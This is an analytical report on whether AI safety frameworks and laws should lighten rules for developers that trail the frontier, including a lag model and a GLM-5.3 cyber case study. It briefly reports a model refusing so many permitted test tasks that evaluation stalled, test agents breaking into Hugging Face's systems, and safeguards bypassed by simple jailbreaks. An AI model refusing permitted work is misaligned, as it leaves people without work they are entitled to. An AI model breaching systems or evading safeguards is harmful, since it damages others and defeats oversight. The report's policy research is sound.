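A February 2026 calculation gives each company's shortest and longest lag over about two years. It compares the company's best model on each date with a straight trend line through the ECI frontier, which rises 15 points a year.

| Developer | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
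| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Ahead of the trend (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| OpenAI | Ahead of the trend (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |

The calculation stops two months before Muse Spark, leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, and uses an older edition of the index with 37 benchmarks. It also depends on the trend line, since strict matching puts Meta about 17 months behind in mid-February instead of 19.5. xAI's longest lag ends with Grok 3's release to programmers in April 2025, and counting from the February launch would shorten it by almost two months.

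The ranges are still useful because their width shows how much a developer's lag can vary. xAI went from its longest lag to its shortest in three months. Google and OpenAI have each been further behind the trend than xAI was in July 2025, so even the leaders look like followers for short periods.

The rankings changed within weeks in mid-2026. Grok 4.5 took fourth place among all models on July 8, scoring 16 points higher than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). By July 17, OpenAI and Moonshot had pushed it down to about seventh. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, xAI fourth and Google seventh.

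Since mid-2025, two releases by these five companies have cut their developer's lag on the ECI by more than six months: Grok 4.20 in February 2026 and Muse Spark in April. Ergo may be a third, which would make the rate roughly one every six months.

Outsiders had almost no notice of how large these jumps would be. Meta had set up a new AI laboratory in the summer of 2025, nine months before Muse Spark, and Amazon said in June that it could catch up, six months before Ergo. Such signs show that a company is trying, but they predict the result poorly, as Musk's forecast for Grok 4.7 shows. The first solid evidence of a model's quality usually arrives on the day of its release, and Epoch's estimate for Muse Spark then moved by 2.5 points over the following months.

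## Where do safety rules get lighter for developers behind the frontier?

Most company safety frameworks apply their rules to any of the company's models that reaches a set level of dangerous capability, whatever rivals' models can do. Nvidia's frontier-model rules cover only a model that beats every other model in the world, and Meta's framework had the same limit until April 2026. Laws in Europe and California use training compute as a proxy for being at the frontier, and California also uses revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. None of these rules depends on how many months a developer trails the frontier.

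### Absolute, relative and stand-in rules

An *absolute* rule sets a capability threshold that doesn't depend on rival models. A *relative* rule compares a developer's model with other models. It may cover only models at or beyond the frontier, or it may exempt risks that rival models already create. A *stand-in* rule uses something easier to measure than capability, such as training compute or revenue.

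The difference between absolute and relative rules matters most for a follower that keeps improving but never catches up. Suppose a threshold is at 160 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier reaches it today and rises 14 points a year, and a follower stays 8 points behind. An absolute rule applies to the follower in about seven months, when its own model reaches 160. A relative rule for frontier models never applies to it, even when its models reach 180. (No framework sets its thresholds in ECI points, but the logic is the same for a test of hacking skill.)

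*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, distinguishes fixed historical standards from *marginal risk* assessments, which count only the risk that a new model adds. Fixed standards are consistent and clear, but developers have a reason to dislike relying on them alone, because they could hold a developer back if its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards.

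### Absolute thresholds

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, has one threshold each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them. Amazon commits not to release such a model without adequate safeguards.

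Amazon also tests models that are not at the frontier. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite for all three dangers, after an earlier report on Nova Premier. Even the stronger Nova 2.0 Pro had not reached the top group of models.

The words in brackets could make Amazon's threshold relative. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but doesn't say whether a rival's AI model counts. If rival models count, the threshold rises whenever someone releases a stronger one. A model as good at developing attacks as Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 would clearly have crossed the threshold in February 2025, but today Amazon could argue that such a model adds little to what anyone can download.

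xAI used to compare its models with people. According to xAI (2025), outside testers had found that its models "remain below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional", so it relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. For biology and chemistry it had additional filters and a numerical limit, which was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The lighter treatment of cyber didn't depend on xAI's position. Its Grok 4 had been level with the frontier that July, so an absolute rule can be light for a leader too.

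The current version (xAI, 2026) took effect on June 30 and contains neither the comparison nor the limit. xAI now writes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. It will go ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", based on risk tiers that xAI mentions but does not describe. The rule is still absolute because it doesn't depend on rivals, but outsiders can't tell where the threshold is.

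Meta publishes the score thresholds it uses to rate a model's hacking risk. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in force since April 2026, testers first give a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and does not deploy the model before running harder and more realistic tests.

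Ten attempts make this first threshold fairly easy to cross. A model with a 13% chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt has a chance of

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%

of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent.

Meta also defines its baseline more clearly than Amazon does. Its cyber scenarios cover models that make an attack much cheaper or faster than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so Meta can't discount the risk from its own model because a rival's frontier model offers similar help.

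A model behind the frontier has already reached one of Meta's risk thresholds. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model reached the "high risk" level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released it in July after adding safeguards it judged sufficient. At the time, Muse Spark 1.1 was about ten points below the best model on the Artificial Analysis index.

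### Rules that cover only frontier models

Nvidia has the clearest relative rule. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence", and add that Nvidia is not developing any. A model that equalled or trailed the best in the world would not qualify.

Nvidia also assesses the risk of models it doesn't consider frontier. It rates each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings sets the model's risk level. Level 5 requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Frontier models are always level 5, and so are agents that act without their user's approval. The definition of "frontier" mainly affects which models would get Nvidia's special tests for extreme dangers, such as help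 with weapons.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, defined frontier AI in almost the same words, as models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The April 2026 version replaced this with two criteria, and meeting either is enough:

- **Capability.** The model is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area "than our existing models or the most advanced models", or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe.
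- **Compute.** Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it.

Because Meta's new definition of frontier AI compares a model with "our existing models," a follower's model can qualify even if it trails other developers' models. Meta made the change on April 7, 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. Muse Spark scored about six points below GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, so by general capability it would not have counted as frontier AI under the old definition. But it scored about 20 points above Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous best, so it very likely exceeds Meta's existing models in at least one risk area, which is enough under the new definition.

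The same revision loosened Meta's rules for models that reach a risk threshold. Previously, Meta had to stop developing a model rated "critical" and could not release one rated "high". It can now proceed in both cases if its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

Another change made the "high" level easier to reach. Under the old standard, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is hard to show when several rivals offer the same ability. Now it has to "substantially contribute" to one. Part of the definition of "critical" still uses "uniquely enable".

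### Counting only the added risk

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk levels, which it defines in absolute terms. For example, a model is high-risk in cyber if it gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. But Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to existing tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models".

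Microsoft's final rating is partly relative, and the comparison is with open-weight models instead of the frontier. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has produced working attacks on Firefox. If a new Microsoft model could do the same but no more, Microsoft could treat its added risk as small. Microsoft doesn't specify how large the added ability must be, or how much weight the comparison carries against the absolute descriptions.

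TechNode reported that DeepSeek uses the same comparison as the main test in its policy on releasing weights, and treats its own red lines as an absolute limit.

Leaders have used the same argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers the case where another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, on several conditions. It would have to

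1. rigorously confirm that this had happened;
2. judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. announce the change publicly;
4. keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. Whether the company adopted the protocols depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

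Anthropic has changed its policy a lot since. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so the strictest measures depend on other developers. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as current. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommended that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0.

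These clauses lighten the rules for leaders. If a follower publishes the weights of a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a leader has grounds to weaken its own safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specified a test for deciding whether a rival's model is equally dangerous. Measurements conflict on whether GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are equally dangerous.

### Compute and revenue

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Unlike Nvidia's definition, this includes models that only equal the best. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

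A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results, parameter count and number of users. It can adjust the threshold as technology changes, but the Act sets no schedule for this.

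California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, uses training compute and revenue as stand-ins for capability. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute count includes later fine-tuning, and the revenue count includes affiliated companies. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft therefore easily exceed the revenue threshold, however capable their models are.

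These thresholds group developers quite differently than a capability index does. The table applies them to some of Epoch AI's compute estimates. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
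| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5 was the most capable model in the world when OpenAI released it but was probably below California's training-compute threshold, while Grok 4 scored lower and was well above it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 probably took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 above the EU threshold and far below California's.

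A fixed compute threshold also gets easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient. At the usual threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a capability level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take about 5.8 × 10^25 in six months and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A developer that reaches the same level six months after a leader can therefore avoid the duties that applied to the leader, even if it is no more efficient than other developers at the time.

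SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, though some company frameworks leave room for that argument.

Companies have begun to copy the legal thresholds. Microsoft revised its framework in 2026 so that its first round of tests covers every model that the EU, California and New York laws treat as a frontier model. The tests also cover a model that Microsoft modifies if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original compute of another company's model is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

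### Models no riskier than ones already assessed

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer can use this reduction for one risk at a time. Its model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect that differences between the two would increase the risk.

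The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know in detail how it works and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes that developers know this about their own models, but a follower rarely knows it about a rival's closed model, so it usually can't use the current leader's model as its reference. In practice, the rule mostly helps a developer that releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already assessed.

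An exempt model doesn't need testing by outside evaluators, and its developer can skip some of the regular updates to its safety report. The example framework that METR (2025) drafted from the Code has a section on such models. Developers also use this kind of comparison outside the EU rules. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a relative capability assessment, in which a developer infers a new model's risk by comparing it with models the developer has already evaluated.

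Small and medium-sized firms can follow the Code in simplified ways and ask the EU's AI Office for help. Firms qualify based on their size, not their models' capabilities, so a small company at the frontier would benefit, while Meta or Amazon would not, however far behind they were.

### Who decides, and when they check again

Companies nearly always decide which of their own rules apply. The table shows who decides, on what evidence and how often. It uses SB 53 as signed in 2025 and the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

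| Rule | Kind | Evidence | Who decides | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Absolute | Benchmarks, expert attacks, trials with people | Senior leadership | Before major model updates; framework yearly |
| xAI | Absolute | Benchmarks, not named | xAI, no post named | Models yearly |
| Meta | Relative or compute for scope, then absolute | Tests with published pass marks | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Framework yearly; a model's report when its risks change |
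| Microsoft | Legal thresholds for scope, then absolute and relative | Benchmarks, expert tests | Executive officers or their delegates | Models every six months; framework yearly |
| Nvidia | Relative | None named for frontier status | A committee, for the highest risk level | No fixed interval |
| EU AI Act | Relative, with compute as a stand-in | FLOP | European Commission | Developers can request reassessment six months after designation |
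| EU Code of Practice | Relative to an assessed model | Benchmarks | Developer, reporting to the AI Office | Every six months for its most capable models, with exemptions |
| SB 53 | Stand-in | FLOP, revenue | Developer, with enforcement by the state | Revenue and framework yearly |

Microsoft has the most regular schedule of the companies. Its first round of tests covers general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and includes only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. As the best models improve, Microsoft therefore has to replace its tests with harder ones. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, but Microsoft doesn't say which benchmarks it uses or what score counts as frontier.

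Developers can also test more often when a model reaches a warning level, instead of keeping to a fixed interval. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind increased its testing and brought forward its safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, even though the model had not crossed the capability threshold.

Among the company rules that depend on a developer's position, Nvidia's specifies no measurement. Microsoft's comparison with open-weight models and the two leaders' clauses specify what to compare but not how. Meta's definition relies on a judgement about what is "reasonably likely" unless the model passes the compute threshold. The stand-in laws are far more precise, but they use measures of something other than capability.

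Cohere doesn't fit any of the three kinds. In its framework, Cohere (2025) rates potential harms by how likely and severe they are when its business customers use its models. It rates the likelihood of someone using a model to write malware as "Low in enterprise contexts", because companies control what their staff do. Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a public chatbot would pose different risks. The method would give the same rating to a much more capable model with the same customers, unless Cohere changed its assumptions. Cohere plans to update the framework as it develops better practices, but sets no date.

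Mistral, Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) and MiniMax had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had published no safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, which commits it to writing a framework and giving it to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last in July 2026.

Outside graders find written safety frameworks of all kinds weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. A framework combining the best of the twelve answers to each criterion would have scored only 54%. The Future of Life Institute found in July that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

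Safety rules for followers can be lighter based on their own models' capabilities rather than how far they trail rivals. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers that are not yet at the forefront. They start with preliminary tests that take few resources, and take on fuller measures when a model crosses a general capability threshold, even if the leaders have moved further ahead in the meantime.

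## Does a developer stay behind long enough to justify lighter safety measures?

A lag of four to eight months is usually too short to justify lighter safety measures by itself. A follower could safely wait for the leaders before building its own safeguards only if it could build them in a month or two and checked its position at least every quarter. Yearly reviews, which several company frameworks use, are too slow for any lag in that range. Lighter rules are easier to defend for a developer whose own model is too weak to be dangerous, whatever its rivals' models can do.

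### Lag, build time and reviews

Suppose that a leader's model reaches a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks without help, at month 0. A follower under lighter rules builds no safeguards against that danger until it sees that a leader has got there. Whether it finishes in time depends on three quantities:

- **L**, the lag. The follower's own model reaches the capability L months after the leader's.
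- **B**, the build time. The follower needs B months to build and test safeguards.
- **R**, the review interval. The follower checks every R months whether a leader has crossed the threshold.

In the worst case, the leader crosses the threshold the day after a review. The follower finds out R months later and finishes its safeguards B months after that. Waiting is therefore safe only if

L > B + R.

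Since nobody knows L exactly, the follower should first subtract a margin for error. The estimated lag of any single model is uncertain by at least two months, so the margin should be at least about two months.

L is a forward-looking lag for one danger. Most published lags, such as Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models in 2026, are backward-looking and measure general capability. They can overestimate or underestimate L. For GPT-5, the backward-looking lag was less than half the time a follower actually took to catch up.

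Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of B, but three figures give some idea of it. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work. scaling01 thought American companies' more thorough safety testing might account for about a month. SemiAnalysis estimated 114 days, or 3.7 months, passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. The first figure is probably too low, because Z.ai's safeguards turned out to be weak. The last may be too high, because some of those 114 days went into work unrelated to safety.

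The table shows the months to spare (L − B − R) for a follower that reviews its position every three months. A negative number means its model can reach the capability before the safeguards are ready.

| Lag | B = 0.5 months | B = 1 month | B = 3.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0 | −2.7 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| 8 months | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Only three of the nine cases remain positive after subtracting the two-month margin, and none of them has the long build time. With a six-month lag and a one-month build time, quarterly reviews are barely too slow. If the build time is 3.7 months instead, the follower would need to review its position about every nine days.

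Yearly reviews cannot guarantee that the follower is ready in time in any of these cases, because the time between reviews (R) is longer than the lag (L). If the reviews fall at random times relative to the leader's breakthrough, the follower has a (L − B) / R chance of being ready in time, where B is the build time. With a six-month lag, that chance is 5/12, or 42%, for a one-month build time and 19% for the long build time.

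Yearly reviews are workable only with a much longer lag. Mistral was 16.3 months behind on Epoch's index in April. With yearly reviews, a one-month build time and a two-month margin, it would have had 1.3 months to spare.

### How a jump or a misjudgement breaks the condition

The condition treats the lag, L, as fixed, but a single release can change it. On April 7, 2026, Meta was 18.8 months behind. With a one-month build time, a two-month margin and yearly reviews, Meta would have met the condition that day with 3.8 months to spare and qualified for lighter rules. Muse Spark came out the next day and cut the lag to 4.6 months, with the next review a year away. xAI's Grok 4 was level with the frontier at its release, so L was roughly zero and xAI could not have met the condition with any build time.

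Meta knew about Muse Spark in advance, so an honest internal review would have taken it into account, while a regulator looking at Meta's released models would have seen only Llama 4.

Underestimating a model has a similar effect. If a developer believes it is eight months behind but is really five, it has three months less to spare than it thinks. This can happen even when a developer is looking for the skill in question. The model card *GLM-5.3* says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up post-training, even though the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released 59 days earlier. In a two-hour timed test of attack development, GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 105.

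A review in June would have measured the 29, which was accurate for the model Z.ai had then but a poor guide to the one it released in August.

### A test case: Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from commercial release. Three weeks later, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that such models would shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of how long a follower takes to catch up with a dangerous capability, although it only partly matched Mythos Preview.

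| Date in 2026 | Days since Mythos Preview | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| August 14 | 129 | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| August 28 | 143 | Z.ai releases the weights |
| September 17 | 163 | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| September 29 | 175 | Anthropic publishes its tests |
| October 29–30 | 205–206 | Epoch AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute publish theirs |

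Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. The most likely explanation is that Z.ai restricted only the sensitive exploit functions to vetted partners, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

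Z.ai used the two weeks for further safety evaluation with those partners. It also described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The news summary *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

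Z.ai also promoted the model as a tool for defenders. It published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source maintainers' code. Axios reported that over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity.

Most of the protection ended on August 28, because screening and monitoring depend on Z.ai's control of the service and don't come with the weights. Refusal training does, but AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release.

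GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection against criminals, who fall outside its security review requirement and wouldn't comply with it anyway. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the licence requires a review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service.

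The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, though automated systems make some of these. It also lists 37 compressed versions. Compression matters because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs large machines. (The figure of 320 billion that sometimes appears for it belongs to a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash.)

Outside testers then found that the safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor, so the comparison needs some caution, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiments had similar results. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that no provider's safeguards intervened, not even Z.ai's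 own.

Z.ai's hosted service should have had all three layers of protection, but they evidently weren't strict enough to stop a request that the researchers had framed as legitimate security work. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest success took 12 hours. For the most recent versions of Firefox, it had to combine a flaw from the published fixes with a second, unpublished one. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

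In the model, the sequence gives a lag of 129 days to the launch. A follower that started building safeguards on April 7 and needed SemiAnalysis's 114 days would have finished on July 30, with 15 days to spare, so it would have needed a review at least every 15 days. With reviews on the first day of each quarter, it would have missed Mythos Preview by six days in April and found out on July 1, 44 days before the launch, which is enough time for a two-week or one-month build but not a 114-day one. A review each January would have missed both models.

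The best public estimate of the cyber lag also came late. AISI published its range of four to seven months in July, about three months into the lag. The range implies that a follower would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November, and GLM-5.3 arrived a week into that window. Anyone who planned for the middle of the range would have been ready more than a month too late.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of what its own model could do, which is how an absolute threshold works. It did not rely on its lag behind the frontier. Two weeks was not enough time to produce safeguards that held.

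### The case for lighter rules

Safety work has a high fixed cost, which is hardest for small developers to afford. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on API usage to find out what GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox and about the same on Chrome, but they still could not rule out that better prompts would let it break Chrome. A start-up with a mid-sized model might have to pay for similar investigations of several dangers, most of which its model can't cause. Rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow would also leave the technology in fewer hands. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) quotes a version of this concern from Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

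Cost is a good reason not to require every safety measure of every developer, but a weaker reason to base exemptions on lag, because Meta and Amazon are followers too and neither is short of money. Finding out whether a model might be dangerous is also much cheaper than finding out exactly how dangerous it is. By AISI's figures, a full run of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network costs about $46, so the ten runs AISI gives each model would cost about $460. Building the network costs more, but a public institute can build it once and test many developers' models on it.

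The second argument is that a model adds little risk if stronger ones are already available. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) defends a strong version of this. Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April. Lambert argues that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. On this view, the warnings of disaster were a testable prediction that was on course to fail.

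After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, Lambert no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for the expensive changes software companies now face. But Lambert still largely stands by the argument and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. In the Firefox case, the attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website.

GLM-5.3 is a weak test of what an April leak would have done, though. By August 28, defenders had had 143 days to find and fix flaws, many of them with Mythos Preview itself, and an April leak would have given them no such time. A month or two is also a short period to look for harm, because many break-ins are discovered long afterwards. Lambert's evidence does count against the most extreme warnings, and it suggests that the head start helped.

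The argument about added risk also depends on what "available" means. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, and the public versions of the leading models have safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes SaferAI's tests, in which the older GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

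The risk a follower adds depends on how its model compares with the strongest one that will already help an attacker. Closed models sometimes will. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards on nearly any topic) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can patch the jailbreaks they learn about, and the strongest model without working safeguards is usually the best open-weight one. A follower whose model beats that one adds risk even if it trails the closed frontier by six months. DeepSeek's policy makes this comparison, and Microsoft's does in part.

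The argument for lighter safety measures works well for a developer behind the best open-weight model. If Mistral released weights that were worse than GLM-5.3 at every dangerous skill, an attacker would have no reason to use them. The argument works less well for a group of developers near the top, because each can say that it adds only a little to what the last one released. On ExploitBench, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 32% in July and GLM-5.3 54% in August. Moonshot could have called its eight-point gain small, but that gain and the larger one that followed more than doubled the score in two months.

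Followers can also learn from the leaders' safety work, which shortens B. A leader has to discover which misuse to expect and which filters catch it, while a follower can read about the results. Some tools are also free to download. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules, and says it matches models seven times its size.

This is a real saving for a follower that runs its own closed service. It helps much less with open weights, because filters like Shieldstral work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on. Z.ai copied closed-service methods, which no longer applied when people ran the weights themselves.

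The last argument is that the lag gives defenders a head start, which Anthropic's partners used in Project Glasswing. Open-weight followers also help defenders. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems this summer, guardrails kept the American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Strict safeguards hinder defenders, and requiring every developer to adopt them would have left Hugging Face with fewer options.

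Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Fixing a flaw in open-source software also means publishing the fix, and in the Firefox experiment GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks in less than two days. Each repair therefore gives hints to anyone with a strong enough model, so a head start in finding flaws is worth less than it seems when updates reach users slowly. The head start also comes from the leader's caution and the follower's delay, and neither is a reason to relax the follower's rules when the delay ends.

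Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and considers it impossible to keep dangerous models away from criminals. It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and worry less about guardrails and export bans than about securing their own and companies' systems. The advice about defence is sound whatever one thinks of the rest. But governments can improve security while also using guardrails and export bans, and if dangerous models are certain to spread eventually, each month of delay gives them more time to strengthen their defences.

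### The case against

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues for judging risk in absolute terms, because an AI system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the US whether or not an American system is better at it. Remler also thinks that rankings make for bad policy, since they encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

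Remler's report is about China, and much of it concerns dangers that have little to do with capability thresholds, such as censorship and economic dependence. Still, its main argument applies to any follower. The victim of an attack is no better off because a stronger model exists somewhere else. Remler notes, for example, that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That weakness is in the safeguards and doesn't indicate how many months DeepSeek trails, so a rule based on lag wouldn't detect it.

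Absolute standards also have a problem, because the harm a given skill can do depends on the defences it meets. On October 27, Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw used in the most recent Firefox attacks, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. As a result, GLM-5.3 can do less to an up-to-date browser today than it could in September. An absolute threshold should move as defences improve, but a rival's stronger model is a good reason to move it only if defenders are using that model.

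The second objection concerns open weights, which a developer can neither monitor nor withdraw after release. A closed follower that finishes its safeguards two months late exposes the public for those two months, but an open-weight follower that does the same leaves the copies already downloaded permanently unprotected. The two kinds of developer therefore need different margins for error.

Supporters of open weights can argue that an old model's weights are mostly harmless once much better models exist and software developers have fixed the flaws it can exploit. This holds for browsers that update themselves every week, but much less for hospital or factory machinery, which may go years without an update.

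Refusal training is often easy to undo, so an open-weight follower may be unable to build an effective safeguard however long it has. B, the number of months it needs to build safeguards, could therefore be infinite, in which case no lag would be long enough.

The third objection is that followers often judge their own position. Estimates of V4 Pro's lag ranged from 2.2 months to about eight, depending on the tests, so a developer could give its customers the short figure and its regulator the long one without lying to either. So far, companies have preferred to market themselves as close to the frontier. DeepSeek estimated a shorter lag for its model than CAISI did, and Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to delay. This preference offers some protection against false claims of being behind. But that protection would weaken if being behind earned a developer a valuable exemption,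 and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, as when Z.ai was surprised by its own model.

### Comparing the remedies

There are four main ways to fix a rule based on lag, and they differ in what tells the follower to act.

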